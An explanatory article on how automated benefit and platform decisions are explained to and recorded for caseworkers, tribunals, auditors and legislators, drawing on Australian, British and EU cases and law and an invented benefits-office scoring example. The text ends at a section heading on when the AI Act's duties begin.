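# Explaining automated governance decisions to human overseers, and the trade-offs of publishing decision logs

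## What are automated governance decisions, and who oversees them?

Governments and large online platforms use software to decide, or help decide, what happens to people under their rules, such as which benefit claims officials investigate, whose payments stop and which posts are removed. An automated governance decision is any such decision about a person or organisation that software makes or largely determines. The software can be anything from a short list of if-then rules to an artificial intelligence (AI) system that reads records and fills in forms. An overseer is anyone whose job includes checking these decisions. Caseworkers, appeal bodies, auditors, regulators, courts and legislatures are all overseers, but they have very different powers and see very different parts of the record.

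### From fixed rules to language-model agents

The simplest systems apply rules that people wrote. Australia's Targeted Compliance Framework, in use since 2018, covers people on unemployment payments, who must search for jobs, attend appointments and complete other tasks in return. The Commonwealth Ombudsman, which investigates federal agencies, describes the steps in *Automation in the Targeted Compliance Framework* (2025). A person who misses a task without a valid reason may get a demerit point. Five demerits lead to a penalty zone, with two checks along the way on whether the person is capable of meeting the requirements. In the penalty zone, the first failure costs one week's payment, the second costs two weeks' payment, and the third cancels the payment, so the person has to wait four weeks and apply again. A mostly automated computer system runs this process, but anyone with the rules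 and the person's file could in principle work out the result by hand.

The government paused the penalties in stages from July 2024, for reasons related to who was actually making the decisions. The Department of Employment and Workplace Relations (DEWR) restarted two elements on 26 October 2026 and expects to restart the rest in early 2027. The Antipoverty Centre, a campaign group that opposes the restart, says in *Advocacy organisations alarmed by return of Centrelink payment cancellations* (2026) that more than 80,000 payments were cancelled under the returning rules in a single year before the pause.

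Other systems use a learned model, a program whose rule for turning inputs into outputs comes from data instead of being written by a person. Developers start with past cases whose outcomes they know, such as 100,000 old benefit claims, each marked as right or wrong. They choose a formula with adjustable numbers, and a training procedure gradually changes those numbers until the formula's output fits the known outcomes as closely as possible. The formula then gives each new claim a score, which is in effect an estimate of how much the claim resembles the ones that were wrong. The score reflects patterns in the old cases, including any habit the office had of investigating some groups more than others.

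Britain's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) is testing an AI model to choose which claims for Universal Credit, the main working-age benefit, its staff should review, as IBTimes UK's *DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews* (2026) reported in November. Reviewers look for incorrect payments caused by fraud or honest error. According to DWP's *Targeted Case Review Management Information* (2025), they had checked over 1 million claims by the end of the 2024–25 financial year, and the department was aiming for 5,930 full-time reviewers. At that volume, even a modest flaw in how a model picks claims would affect many people.

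Language-model agents are the newest kind. A language model is a very large learned model that produces text, and an agent is a language model with access to other software, which it uses to look things up and take actions. Route Fifty's *How an AI agent can help caseworkers maintain the ‘human relationship’* (2025) describes an agent that helps county caseworkers with benefit applications. The caseworker gives it the client's name and the web address of the form. The agent searches the county's case management system and other databases for matching data, fills in the fields and lists the ones it could not complete. The caseworker reviews the result before submitting it. Some products do more than draft. Promise, a company that sells benefits software, says its own product combines a language model with fixed logic to handle routine cases, which leaves staff more time for difficult ones.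 Axios' *States are embracing AI to help manage safety-net programs* (2026) found US states increasingly turning to AI to reduce caseloads, while advocates saw little evidence of safeguards.

The checks available to an overseer depend on the kind of system. An overseer can compare a fixed rule with the statute, but a learned model has no written rule to compare, so the overseer has to examine how its scores turn out. DWP did this for an anti-fraud model in Universal Credit. Civil Service World's *What is the cost of DWP’s UC anti-fraud algorithm?* reports that the model was more likely to refer claimants aged 35 and over, but that human reviewers were less likely to find those referrals correct. DWP could measure the effect fully only for age, because it held too little data on other protected characteristics. An agent that combines a language model with fixed logic presumably needs both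 checks.

### Who takes the decision

Agencies tend to stress that a person makes the final decision. In AI Magazine (2026), Missouri's social services department describes its caseworkers as the sole decision-makers on eligibility. DWP says that staff will make all the decisions in its trial. Human involvement matters legally because EU law restricts decisions about people that are made without meaningful human involvement (Rijo, 2026, *Explaining automated decision-making*).

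It is hard to tell whether a decision is automated by checking for an official's signature. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (Darapaneni, Padmaja and Gnana Chaithra, 2026) separates four steps that people often lump together as "the decision": prediction, recommendation, decision and execution. A person can carry out one step and software the next, and the Australian framework shows how much can go wrong in the handover between them.

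Until April 2022, Australian law required officials to cancel a payment once a job seeker in the penalty zone had failed persistently and had no reasonable excuse. Parliament then changed "must" to "may", so officials had to consider whether the person had an excuse and, if not, whether cancelling the payment was appropriate. The software was not changed to match, and when an official rejected the excuse and recorded the failure, the system still cancelled the payment at once. The Commonwealth Ombudsman found that officials did not consider whether cancellation was appropriate, and that the system gave them no way to do so. Over 27 months this happened to 964 job seekers, and a further 45 lost their payments automatically after the department had decided to pause cancellations. All these cancellations under the amended section were unlawful, even though an official had considered the person's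 excuse first.

The Australian decisions therefore count as automated governance decisions, because although a person judged the excuse, software determined the outcome. The department seems to have reached a similar conclusion. Under the heading "Enhanced human decision making" in its *Update on work to return the Targeted Compliance Framework to lawful administration*, DEWR promised to keep the remaining penalties paused until the necessary safeguards exist.

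Britain has had a different version of the problem, in which an automated flag took effect before an official made a decision. When DWP's fraud detector flagged a Universal Credit claim, the department used to put the claim on hold while officials investigated, according to *Universal Credit claims no longer paused while AI fraud checks carried out*. An official eventually decided, but by then the claimant was already waiting for the money. The department dropped the practice after complaints from claimants and politicians.

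### What each overseer can do

A caseworker can stop a single decision before it does any harm if the software lets them intervene in time. The county caseworker can do so while reading an agent's draft application, but the Australian official could not, because their entry on the screen set off the cancellation.

Appeal bodies can reverse a decision after it is made, for the person who appeals, but they are often slow. In *An Australian's Struggle for Support in a System Primed to Punish*, O'Donovan (2026) describes the case of a Mr R, whose unemployment payment the authorities granted on 21 July 2025 and cancelled two days later because he had not entered into a Job Plan in time. The tribunal ruled on his case on 16 July 2026, almost a year later. People also need to know that there is something to appeal against, and a tribunal that hears one case at a time may not notice that hundreds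 of others share the same fault.

Auditors and ombudsmen examine the system as a whole. One example is *DWP's approach to innovation*, published in October 2026 by the UK's National Audit Office, which checks departments' accounts and value for money. The Australian Ombudsman could read drafting instructions, quality checks and correspondence between two agencies, and so could explain that nobody had changed the software because the department believed the 2022 amendment merely described existing practice. A tribunal hearing would be unlikely to reveal this. However, the Ombudsman's report leaves it to the agencies to act on its recommendations. Some overseers now use software themselves. The US Social Security Administration, for example, uses AI to flag possible errors in disability decisions (Magesh, Martin and colleagues, 2026).

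Regulators can impose penalties. Rijo cites an 825 million euro fine on Uber, the ride-hailing platform, over automated decisions. Courts can go further and strike down a system. In a case brought by a think tank and a civil society movement, South Africa's High Court found the automated vetting behind the Social Relief of Distress grant, a payment that began in the pandemic, unconstitutional and invalid. The government appealed, and as of August 2026 the case was headed to the Supreme Court of Appeal, according to Wits University's *Governments shouldn’t rely on AI to decide who gets a social grant* (2026).

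Legislatures can change the law and question ministers, but both powers are weaker than they sound. The same Australian act that turned "must" into "may" also required the department to set out a framework of digital protections for job seekers. More than four years later the framework is still a draft; DEWR consulted the public on it in September 2026. In October 2026 the British MP Ben Spencer asked how many claims AI or machine-learning models had referred for investigation each year since 2023, what proportion officials had upheld, and how the rates differed by protected characteristic. The reply, in UK Parliament's *Social Security Benefits* (2026), was that the department does not use such models to refer claims "directly for fraud investigation", and it included no referral figures. Four weeks later, news came of the trial that uses AI to select claims for review. The two statements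 are compatible, because a review for accuracy is not a fraud investigation, and a member of staff may check the model's selections before any referral. But an MP would need to know the department's internal categories quite well to word a question that gets the figures.

### A worked example: the benefits office

An invented benefits office makes it easier to compare what these overseers would need. The office does not exist, and its formula is simpler than most real ones. For every claimant its software counts address changes, late documents and the months since the office last reviewed the claim, and computes:

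score = 10 × address changes + 5 × late documents + 2 × months since last review

The office suspends a claimant's payment if the score is 50 or more. A claimant might have changed address twice, submitted three documents late and gone nine months since the last review.

| Input | Value | Weight | Points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Address changes | 2 | 10 | 20 |
| Late documents | 3 | 5 | 15 |
| Months since last review | 9 | 2 | 18 |
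| **Score** | | | **53** |

The score is 53, so the payment stops. An official might have picked the weights 10, 5 and 2, or a training procedure might have fitted them to old cases. The arithmetic is the same either way, but the office would have to defend the weights differently.

The office could account for this decision in three ways that people often confuse, one of which is an explanation. An explanation gives the reasons for one decision, and it is faithful if it reports what actually produced that decision. If the office told the claimant that it had found irregularities in the claim, the explanation would be plausible but untrue, because the formula doesn't test for irregularities. A faithful letter would give the three counts, the weights and the threshold, and the claimant would then see that 18 of the 53 points came from the office's own delay in reviewing the claim.

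Even a faithful explanation leaves a lot out. In *If transparency is the solution, are we really addressing the problems*, Smith (2025) argues that telling someone why they were refused a benefit may reveal nothing about biased data or the influence of private vendors. In the invented office, the letter would not show whether people who move house often are in fact more likely to be overpaid, or whether the documents were late because the post room was slow.

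A decision log can help answer such questions. It has one entry for each decision, which here might include the case number, the date, the three inputs, the score, the outcome, the reason and the version of the formula. A single entry adds little to a good letter, but with ten thousand entries and the results of later reviews, an auditor could work out how many suspended claimants were entitled to their money all along, or whether suspensions jumped after a change to the weights. Most logs stay inside the organisation, but some are public, such as the EU's database of platforms' decisions to restrict content.

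A public register is a published list of the systems in use, without their individual decisions. The invented office's entry might give the tool's name, its purpose and perhaps its supplier. The claimant could learn from it that a score exists, but not that their own was 53. *Government automated-decision-making*, an article on the OECD's AI policy site, counts only about 80 active registers of public algorithms worldwide and finds most of them sparse. The registers include rule-based systems as well as AI, which matters because a statement about AI alone can leave out other automation. DEWR's public statement on its use of AI, as reproduced by ANU Cybernetics, includes the sentence "AI is not used for automated decision making". That may well be accurate, but a reader could still not realize that the department's fixed rules caused automatic cancellations of people's income.

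Two questions remain open for the claimant on 53 points and everyone else in the office's files. What would a caseworker, a tribunal, an auditor or a legislator each need to know to tell whether the suspension was right, and to act on it if it was not? And how much of the office's record should the public see, given that every entry is about a person and anyone who saw the formula could work out how to stay below 50?

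## What would a full explanation of one decision have to contain?

If the claimant with 53 points asked the benefits office to explain the suspension, they could be asking any of at least six questions. Answering one may leave the others open, and different overseers need different answers.

| Question | Answer in the invented office | Who needs it most |
|---|---|---|
| Which facts did the software use, and were they true? | Two address changes, three late documents and nine months since the last review, with the evidence for each | Caseworker, tribunal |
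| Which rule turned the facts into the result? | The weights 10, 5 and 2, the threshold of 50, and the version in force that day | Tribunal, auditor |
| Why is that rule justified? | The legal power to suspend, and evidence that the three counts predict overpayment | Court, legislature |
| What would have changed the outcome? | One fewer late document, one fewer address change, or a review two months earlier | Claimant, caseworker |
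| How likely is a mistake? | The share of people with similar scores who turned out to be entitled | Auditor, regulator |
| Who answers for the decision? | The officials who approved the weights and the threshold, and any supplier | Legislature, court |

### Facts, rules and reasons

Suppose one of the three documents recorded as late had arrived on time and then sat in the office's post room for a week. The correct count would be two and the score 48, so the office should have kept paying. A tribunal that only repeated the calculation would get 53 again and find nothing wrong. It needs the evidence behind each count, such as the date each document reached the building. A caseworker needs the same evidence before the payment stops.

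Whether the rule is justified is partly a legal question. In *What's in the Box?*, Olsen, Slosser and colleagues (2019) distinguish a legal explanation from a causal one, which would trace how the computer reached its output. They argue that administrative law requires only a legal explanation, in which the agency refers to the law behind the decision and the facts that this law makes relevant. In their example, a Danish municipality that refuses to compensate a parent for earnings lost while caring for a sick child has to explain why the illness does not count as serious under the statute. They would hold software to the same standard as a human official, and would let an agency use it only if a caseworker cannot immediately tell its decisions from human ones.

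This standard has the advantage that courts already know how to apply it, but software can attach good legal reasons to a result it reached in some other way. If the office's letter cited the right section of the statute and the three late documents, it would look to the claimant like the work of a careful official, even though the office's own delay had helped push the score past 50. A tribunal can question an official whose reasons look doubtful, but when software produces the result, the tribunal needs a faithful account of the calculation as well as the legal ground.

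The other part of the justification is empirical and, like the likelihood of a mistake, depends on results from many cases. If later reviews found that 70 of every 100 people suspended with scores between 50 and 55 were entitled to their money, a caseworker would have good reason to check a score of 53 more carefully. Nobody could work out that figure from the claimant's file alone, so a full explanation has to draw on other people's cases.

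In *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement*, an article about US law, Caputo (2026) points out that outsiders need to know which official or institution is behind an action, as well as the reasons for it. In the invented office, an analyst may have picked the weights, a manager the threshold and a supplier the software. A legislator who thinks 50 is too low needs to know which of them to question.

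### Keeping records of the whole process

Most of these answers are outside the formula. Cobbe, Lee and Singh conclude in *Reviewable Automated Decision-Making* (2021) that organisations should keep records of the whole process around a model so that others can review it. They take the idea from English administrative law, under which courts generally examine whether an official reached a decision properly rather than whether it was right. For example, the official must consider everything relevant and nothing irrelevant or factually wrong, and must not hand the decision over entirely to someone else. A judge can apply these tests to software without understanding how the model works, by looking at which inputs the designers chose, which data they trained the model on and what officials did with its output.

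The framework divides the process into four stages. The right-hand column shows what the invented office might keep at each.

| Stage | Steps | Records in the invented office |
|---|---|---|
| Commissioning | Defining the problem, assessing impact, procurement | Why the office wanted a score, who might lose out, the supplier's contract |
| Model building | Collecting and preparing data, training, testing | Which old cases produced the weights, and how often the score was wrong in tests |
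| Decision-making | Deployment, use, consequences | The inputs, score and version for each claimant, what the caseworker did, when the payment stopped |
| Investigation | Audit, disclosure | What auditors found, what the office changed, who received which records |

Cobbe and her co-authors insist that records of the decision-making stage show what actually happens, because practice often departs from the written procedure. A log of what followed each official's entry would have revealed the missing step in the unlawful Australian cancellations.

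Cobbe and colleagues ask that information be relevant to the person who will use it, accurate, proportionate and comprehensible. A regulator checking compliance and a court deciding who is liable for harm would need different extracts from the same records. Cobbe and colleagues do not want organisations to record everything, because a huge archive is a privacy risk for the people in it and reviewers may not find what they need.

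The framework offers a way to work out what to record, but leaves the details to each organisation and to further research. Its main weakness as a safeguard is that an organisation choosing its own records may leave out the awkward ones. Caputo would make part of this record-keeping a legal duty. US agencies would have to keep a dossier on each AI system behind an official action, covering its purpose, evaluation, monitoring and versions, and this would become part of the record that courts review. One dossier could serve ten thousand suspensions, which keeps the cost down, but it could not show whether a particular claimant's document was late.

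### A contract for 10 euros a month

An Austrian dispute shows how hard it can be to check an explanation from the outside. *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), a judgment of the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU), describes how a mobile phone operator refused a customer, known as CK, a contract costing 10 euros a month. The operator relied on an automated credit assessment by the company Dun & Bradstreet Austria. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main data protection law, lets people subject to such decisions ask for "meaningful information about the logic involved". CK did so, and the Austrian data protection authority ordered the company to answer.

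The company went to court, arguing that a trade secret entitled it to withhold anything further. It had sent CK a score and told her that it had weighted certain socio-demographic data about her equally. In October 2019 Austria's Federal Administrative Court found that this was not enough. But Vienna's city council, whose job was to enforce the ruling, decided that the company had met its obligation, although it had given CK nothing further since the judgment. CK then challenged the council in the Vienna Administrative Court.

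The Vienna court noticed that the explanation didn't fit the decision. According to the information that CK received, including the score, her credit standing was very good. The profile behind the refusal treated her as unable to pay even 10 euros a month. So the court appointed an expert to work out what the company would have to disclose. The expert's minimum was:

- the personal data behind each factor in the score, such as date of birth, address and sex
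- the mathematical formula
- the value that the company gave CK on each factor
- the exact intervals within which different data get the same value (for instance, if everyone aged 30 to 39 gets the same points)

The expert also wanted a list of scores that the company had calculated by the same rule in the six months before and the six months after CK's score. Advocate General Richard de la Tour (2024), who advises the Court's judges before they rule, describes the request slightly differently in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, as a list of at least 25 comparable profiles, not anonymised, from the same period. In both accounts, CK needed other people's results to verify what the company told her.

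For example, suppose the invented office wanted to hide how much its own delay had counted. It could tell the claimant that the weights were 10 for an address change, 11 for a late document and 0 for each month since the last review. The claimant could not detect the lie from their own figures, because 10 × 2 + 11 × 3 + 0 × 9 is also 53. They could detect it by checking the figures of someone with one address change, two late documents and twelve months since the last review, for whom the real formula gives 44 and the false one gives 32. If the score is a simple weighted sum, the claimant can work out all three weights from the figures of three people, provided those figures differ enough, and then check the weights against everyone else on the list. A credit score with more factors would require figures from more people.

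### What the Court decided

The CJEU ruled in February 2025 that CK had a right to an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to her data, because people cannot effectively contest an automated decision if they don't understand the reasons for it. The company had to make clear which of her data it had used and how, and could not use complexity as a reason to explain nothing. The Court suggested that it might be enough to tell her how far different data would have led to a different result, which is a counterfactual explanation. It also required the company to explain why the result it had disclosed differed from the actual profile. But the Court did not adopt the expert's list. A complex formula would not satisfy the law, and neither would a detailed description of every step, because neither is concise and intelligible enough.

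The word "actually" rules out an explanation that is merely plausible. The judgment leaves unclear how CK could tell whether she had been given one. Richard de la Tour agreed that she had no right to the algorithm itself, but wanted her to have enough information to check for an "objectively verifiable consistency and causal link" between the method and the result. The Court's answer does not include that requirement.

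If material may contain trade secrets or other people's data, the CJEU requires the company to give it to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the competing interests and decides how much the individual may see. The Court held that a country cannot decide the outcome in advance, as Austrian law had done by generally denying access wherever it would compromise a trade secret.

This protects the people on the expert's list, who never agreed to have their credit profiles shown to a stranger. It also makes CK dependent on an official body to do the checking. Richard de la Tour records that the Vienna court had foreseen this problem and recognised that if only an authority sees the details, the person affected may be unable to verify the explanation or challenge the decision. A later commentary on the case, *Dun & Bradstreet*, calls the outcome a pyrrhic victory for people who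 want to contest AI decisions, partly because the balancing procedure is burdensome. The Court's approach does have an advantage, since a regulator could test a formula against thousands of cases, which hardly any individual could do. But someone has to make sure the testing happens, and CK's experience with the city council is not encouraging. More than five years after she won in Austria, the case went back to Vienna for the court there to apply the ruling.

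National courts have since settled some details. In November 2025 a court in Wiesbaden held that SCHUFA, a German credit agency, had to explain the specific factors and weighting behind one consumer's score of 85.96%, according to PPC Land's *German court says SCHUFA must explain why credit scores hurt consumers*. Austria's highest administrative court (Verwaltungsgerichtshof, 2026) was stricter about who can ask for an explanation. It set aside a ruling in favour of a man whose credit score a mail-order company had looked up, because the lower court had not established that any concrete decision followed from it, and the mere possibility of one was not enough. If the benefits office were treated similarly, the claimant on 53 points could demand an explanation, but someone with 45 points and an uninterrupted payment probably could not.

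### Complete or intelligible

The Vienna expert wanted an explanation that CK could verify, while the CJEU wanted one that she could understand. These aims barely conflict in the invented office, where three weights and a threshold fit easily into a letter. They conflict more when a model has hundreds of inputs that affect one another, because a complete account is too long for most people to follow and a short one may be only approximately true. Data Protection Report's *What do organisations need to disclose to individuals about AI* (2025) notes that it is not yet clear what the ruling requires of an organisation whose developers may not fully understand how the model reaches a decision.

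A short explanation also lets the organisation choose what to include. The office could tell the claimant, "You would have kept your payment with one fewer late document," or "You would have kept your payment if we had reviewed your claim two months earlier." Both statements are true and easy to understand, but a claimant who received only the first might never think of challenging the delay.

Simplifying the score can reduce the conflict. SCHUFA has cut its new score to 12 factors, including the consumer's age and the number of recent credit enquiries. PwC Legal's *Financial Services* describes the new score as easier for consumers to understand and for firms to explain. But a simpler score may predict less well, and firms would then make more mistakes even though they could explain their decisions more clearly.

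An organisation can also give a short explanation to the person affected and the full record to an auditor or court, so that one document doesn't have to serve everybody. This fits the approach of Cobbe and her co-authors. But giving two versions works only if they agree, and in CK's case they apparently didn't.

### Tying the explanation to the record

The office could deal with that by linking each statement in its letter to an entry in the decision log. The letter would give the three counts, the score and the version of the formula, and the log would hold the documents behind each count. An auditor could then run the same version on the same inputs and check whether the result was 53. If the office had given the claimant the false weights, the auditor would find that they did not match the version on file. A similar comparison of CK's score with the profile used against her would have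 exposed the discrepancy without the office having to publish the formula.

This method depends on an accurate record. If a clerk stamped the claimant's document a week after it arrived, the letter, the log and the recalculation would all give the same wrong count. The claimant may be the only person who knows this, so the letter still has to list the facts clearly enough for the claimant to dispute them. An organisation could also alter its log after a complaint without being detected, unless someone outside holds a copy or has another way to detect the change. A match between the letter and the log also would not show that the office had the legal power to suspend people for scoring 50.

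### Checking the explanation against the statute

Sunny and Sivan-Sevilla (2026) address that legal question in *A Neuro-Symbolic Framework for Legal Accountability in Public-Sector AI*. They built a system that checks the reasons in a benefits notice against the law, and tried it on CalFresh, California's food assistance programme. A language model, OpenAI's o1, translates the regulations into logical rules, each with its legal citation, and puts the agency's stated reasons into the same form. A solver, a program that checks whether a set of logical statements can all be true together, then combines the rules, the reasons, the facts of the case and the outcome. If they contradict each other, it returns a small set of rules that produce the conflict, so a reviewer knows which provisions to look at.

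One of their cases involved a man in San Diego who lived alone. His monthly income was $728.11 in wages and $1,950.30 in unemployment benefit, or $2,678.41 altogether. The county ended his food assistance because his income exceeded the limit for a one-person household, which the researchers entered as $2,082. The solver found no contradiction. When they changed the outcome to "eligible" and kept the reason the same, the solver found a contradiction and returned the provision on income limits.

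They did the same with 50 cases, ten each on income, residency, citizenship, resources and student status. The solver gave the right verdict on every original and altered case in four categories, and on 90% in the student category. It was worse at finding the provision responsible, scoring between 0.51 for income and 0.83 for citizenship on a measure where 1 is perfect and both missed and irrelevant provisions lower the score.

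These results show that the method works, but the test was easy. All the faulty explanations came from reversing the outcome, and an agency is unlikely to tell people that they qualify because they earn too much. Real mistakes are more likely to involve a forgotten exemption or the wrong limit. The San Diego hearing record contains two income limits, $1,354 under the ordinary rules and $2,082 under a more generous category, and the notice did not specify which one the county meant. The man's income was above both, but if it had been $1,700, the solver's result would have depended on which limit someone had entered. Using one language model for both translations is also risky, because if it misreads the law and the notice in the same way, the two translations will still agree.

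This kind of solver checks for contradictions, so it can pass an explanation that relies on a ground the law never mentions. Suppose the benefits office wrote, "We suspended your payment because your score was 53." This explanation fails only if the encoded law lists the permitted grounds for suspension and treats the list as complete, so a lawyer would have to check that it does. Sunny and Sivan-Sevilla acknowledge that welfare law also contains vague standards and discretionary judgments that formal rules cannot fully capture. They also say that a failed check means the justification is defective, but the person may still have been ineligible.

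Checking an explanation is probably most useful before the notice goes out, when the agency can still correct it easily. For the claimant on 53 points, comparing the explanation with the statute could reveal a missing legal ground, and comparing it with the log could reveal a false calculation. To learn whether frequent movers are overpaid more often, the office would have to review a random sample of claims, including low-scoring ones, and record the results.

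## What does the law require governments to explain and record?

Most laws on automated decisions give rights to the person affected, so the claimant on 53 points can often ask why the payment stopped. Few laws specify what a caseworker or an auditor must be able to find out. The table compares the main duties in the EU and the UK.

| Law | What triggers the duty | Who gets the information | What the organisation must record | Is any of it public? |
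|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 22 and the related information rights (EU) | A decision with legal or similarly significant effects that software takes alone | The person affected | An impact assessment beforehand, but no log of decisions | Not by default |
| AI Act (EU, mostly from December 2027) | An AI system in a listed high-risk use, such as deciding on public benefits | The organisation's own staff, and the person affected on request | Automatic event logs, for at least six months | A database entry about the system, but not its decisions |
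| UK GDPR, Article 22C | A significant decision that software takes alone using personal data | The person affected | No log of decisions | No |
| Duty to inquire (UK common law) | Any decision by a public authority | The official who decides | Nothing specific, though the authority may have to defend its inquiries in court | Only what comes out in court |

### When a score counts as a decision

Rijo explains that Article 22 of the GDPR applies to decisions that rest solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects, such as the refusal of a social benefit. EU regulators treat the article as a ban, so it protects people even if they do not object. An organisation may automate such a decision if a contract makes it necessary, the person explicitly consents, or EU or national law authorises it. A benefits agency would normally rely on a law, because someone who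 needs the money is hardly free to refuse consent.

An organisation might try to avoid the ban by calculating a score and leaving someone else to act on it. In December 2023, in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the CJEU held that a credit score is itself an automated decision if the lender who receives it "draws strongly" on it. Without this rule, SCHUFA could say that it had decided nothing, and the lender might not know how SCHUFA had calculated the score.

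Governments often use software that passes risk scores to officials. In 2024 the Dutch state secretary for taxation asked the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, the country's data protection authority, how the GDPR's ban on fully automated decisions (Article 22) applies to software that selects tax returns for manual checks. The authority replied in *Advies artikel 22 AVG en geautomatiseerde selectie-instrumenten* (2024) that almost any choice a system makes about a person can be a decision, but that the ban covers only decisions with serious enough consequences. A tax assessment or a fine always has a legal effect. An ordinary check that takes a little of the taxpayer's time is usually not serious enough, and neither is a higher chance that someone will find the taxpayer's mistakes. But the effects can easily become serious if an agency automatically stores or shares its risk flags for other uses,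 and the agency would need a specific law to do so.

Dutch law lifts the ban for public bodies as long as they do not base the decision on profiling, which means using personal data to assess or predict something about a person. According to the authority, the tax office is not profiling people if it selects everyone above a certain amount because a different statutory rate applies there, but it is profiling them if it selects them because taxpayers above that amount tend to pose a higher risk. The authority adds that a system that marks 1% of applicants as risky has also profiled the other 99%.

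Under this approach, the invented benefits office would need a specific law with suitable safeguards, because its formula rates people who move often or send documents late as more likely to be overpaid, and their payments stop automatically. It would not need such a law if the score only selected claims for a caseworker to examine before anything happened to the claimant.

The timing of the caseworker's review matters because the authority places human intervention between the system's choice and its consequences. By that test, an official who examined a flagged Universal Credit claim after DWP had started withholding the payment acted too late.

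### How much human involvement is enough

The Dutch data protection authority fined Uber almost 825 million euros after finding that it had broken the ban on fully automated decisions and had not told drivers enough about the automation. According to the European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*, Uber automatically deactivated drivers' accounts temporarily if it suspected fraud or their customer ratings were too low. It permanently deactivated accounts whose ratings stayed low. The case covered incidents between 2018 and 2022 and began with complaints from 171 French drivers, but the Dutch authority handled it because Uber has its European headquarters in the Netherlands.

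France's data protection regulator, CNIL, worked with the Dutch authority on the case. CNIL's *Automated decisions* (2026) attributes the finding to "the complete absence of human intervention in the decision-making process". So the case establishes that an organisation cannot leave people out altogether, but not how much a reviewer must do. On timing, PPC Land's *Dutch regulator fines Uber 825 million euros over automated driver blocking* (2026) quotes the Dutch authority's deputy chair, Monique Verdier: "These decisions should have been looked at first by a human being." Letting drivers complain after they lost access to work would probably not have satisfied her.

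Uber disputes this account. It told Reuters that its policies include human reviews and chances to dispute a suspension, and that it had never automated permanent deactivations, as Sterling reported in *Exclusive-Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*. It also said that suspensions for suspected fraud, such as taking detours to inflate fares, were usually brief. Uber has appealed, and the outcome is far from certain. PPC Land cites a May 2026 analysis that found close to 40% of the total value of announced GDPR fines had been annulled or was under challenge.

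In an earlier case, also about Uber drivers, the company said it had carried out human reviews. The Amsterdam Court of Appeal found in April 2023 that these reviews were only a symbolic act, according to Eurofound's *Amsterdam Court of Appeal rules Uber violated data protection rights*. Having a person somewhere in the process therefore did not exempt the company from the GDPR.

The Dutch authority's guidance is more helpful on what a reviewer must do. Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens' *Better decision-making with AI* (2025) warns that time pressure or an unclear system can affect the reviewer's decision. Digital Policy Alert's *Dutch Data Protection Authority released whitepaper on meaningful human intervention* reports that reviewers must also consider all relevant factors beyond the algorithm's inputs. In its March 2025 draft, the authority wanted reviewers to have real power to overrule the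 software and to use that power when warranted. Its 2024 advice went further on understanding, saying that the official must know how the selection rule works and how it influences the final decision.

In the invented office, a caseworker would therefore need to see how the office's own delay had raised the score. They would also need time to check the evidence and a button to keep the payment going. A caseworker who saw only "53: suspend" could not meet these requirements, however careful they were.

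If a reviewer is meaningfully involved in a decision, the decision is no longer solely automated, so Article 22 and its safeguards do not apply. An agency therefore has a reason to overstate its reviewers' role. To check the agency's description, a regulator needs to know what the reviewers did, but Article 22 does not require a log of it. Even the rate at which reviewers agree with the software would not show whether their involvement was meaningful. If caseworkers confirmed 98 of every 100 suspensions, the software might be very accurate, or nobody might be reading the files. Records of which documents they opened and why they overruled the software would help to distinguish the two.

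Article 22 may also become weaker. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed changing it from an individual right into a list of conditions under which automation is allowed. The proposal would make clear that an organisation may rely solely on an automated decision even if a human could have made it. According to PPC Land, the Uber case would have looked different under that text.

### What the AI Act requires

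The AI Act regulates AI systems according to their risk. Its list of high-risk uses, Annex III, includes public authorities' use of AI to decide whether people are eligible for benefits, or to reduce or revoke those benefits. The duties for high-risk systems apply even if an official takes the final decision.

However, the Act's requirements depend on the technology used, unlike the GDPR's. The Act's preamble excludes software that only carries out rules written by people. The benefits office's formula would probably be exempt if an official had chosen the weights by hand, but the Act could apply if a training procedure had produced them. Software that applies fixed rules, like that of Australia's Targeted Compliance Framework, would probably be exempt too.

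The Act divides responsibility between the provider, which develops the system, and the deployer, which uses it. For a benefits agency that buys its software, the main duties would be:

| Article | Who has the duty | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | Provider | A system that automatically records events throughout its lifetime |
| 13 | Provider | Instructions that cover accuracy, limitations, the meaning of the output and how to collect the logs |
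| 14 | Provider | A design that people can oversee, interpret, override and stop |
| 26 | Deployer | Competent, trained overseers with authority, and storage of the logs for at least six months |
| 86 | Deployer | An explanation on request for a person whom the decision adversely affects |

Article 12 requires logs that help people identify risks and monitor how the system operates, but the Act lists minimum contents only for remote biometric identification, such as face recognition in a crowd. Those logs must include who verified the result. The provider of a benefits system can largely decide which events to record. Its log could show that version 3 of the formula ran at 10:04 and still omit what the caseworker did next or the three counts an auditor would need to recalculate the score.

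The six-month minimum could also be too short. The Australian tribunal ruled on Mr R's cancelled payment almost a year after the cancellation. A European agency that kept its logs for only six months might have deleted them before a similar hearing, unless another law required it to keep them longer.

Article 14 comes closest to a legal definition of what an overseer must understand. The provider has to make it possible for overseers to:

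- understand the system's capabilities and limitations, and notice when it is not working properly
- remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output
- interpret the output correctly
- disregard or reverse the output, or decide not to use the system at all
- interrupt the system safely

This would help the caseworker in the invented office, who could learn from the instructions that scores just above 50 are often wrong and could overrule one. But Article 14 deals mainly with the system in general and does not clearly entitle the caseworker to the reasons for a particular score. The provider also only has to make understanding possible, so an agency could have a well-documented system that its staff do not understand. Article 26 makes the agency responsible for choosing and training those staff. *Meaningful Human Intervention* (2025), the GDPR guidance from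 the Dutch authority, Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, also refers to Article 14, so the two laws may come to require similar things of a reviewer in practice.

Article 86 gives the affected person a right to "clear and meaningful explanations of the role of the AI system" and to the main elements of the decision. According to the guide *EU AI Act Article 86*, it also covers decisions in which a person took part, unlike Article 22 of the GDPR. It does not mention the weights or the threshold. Douglas (2025), in *Understanding Right to Explanation and Automated Decision-Making in Europe’s GDPR*, doubts that organisations can reliably explain the decisions of complex models, because the usual methods only approximate what the models do. He would allow full automation only for models that people can trace from input to output, which would permit the invented office's formula but rule out many learned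 models.

### When the AI Act's duties begin

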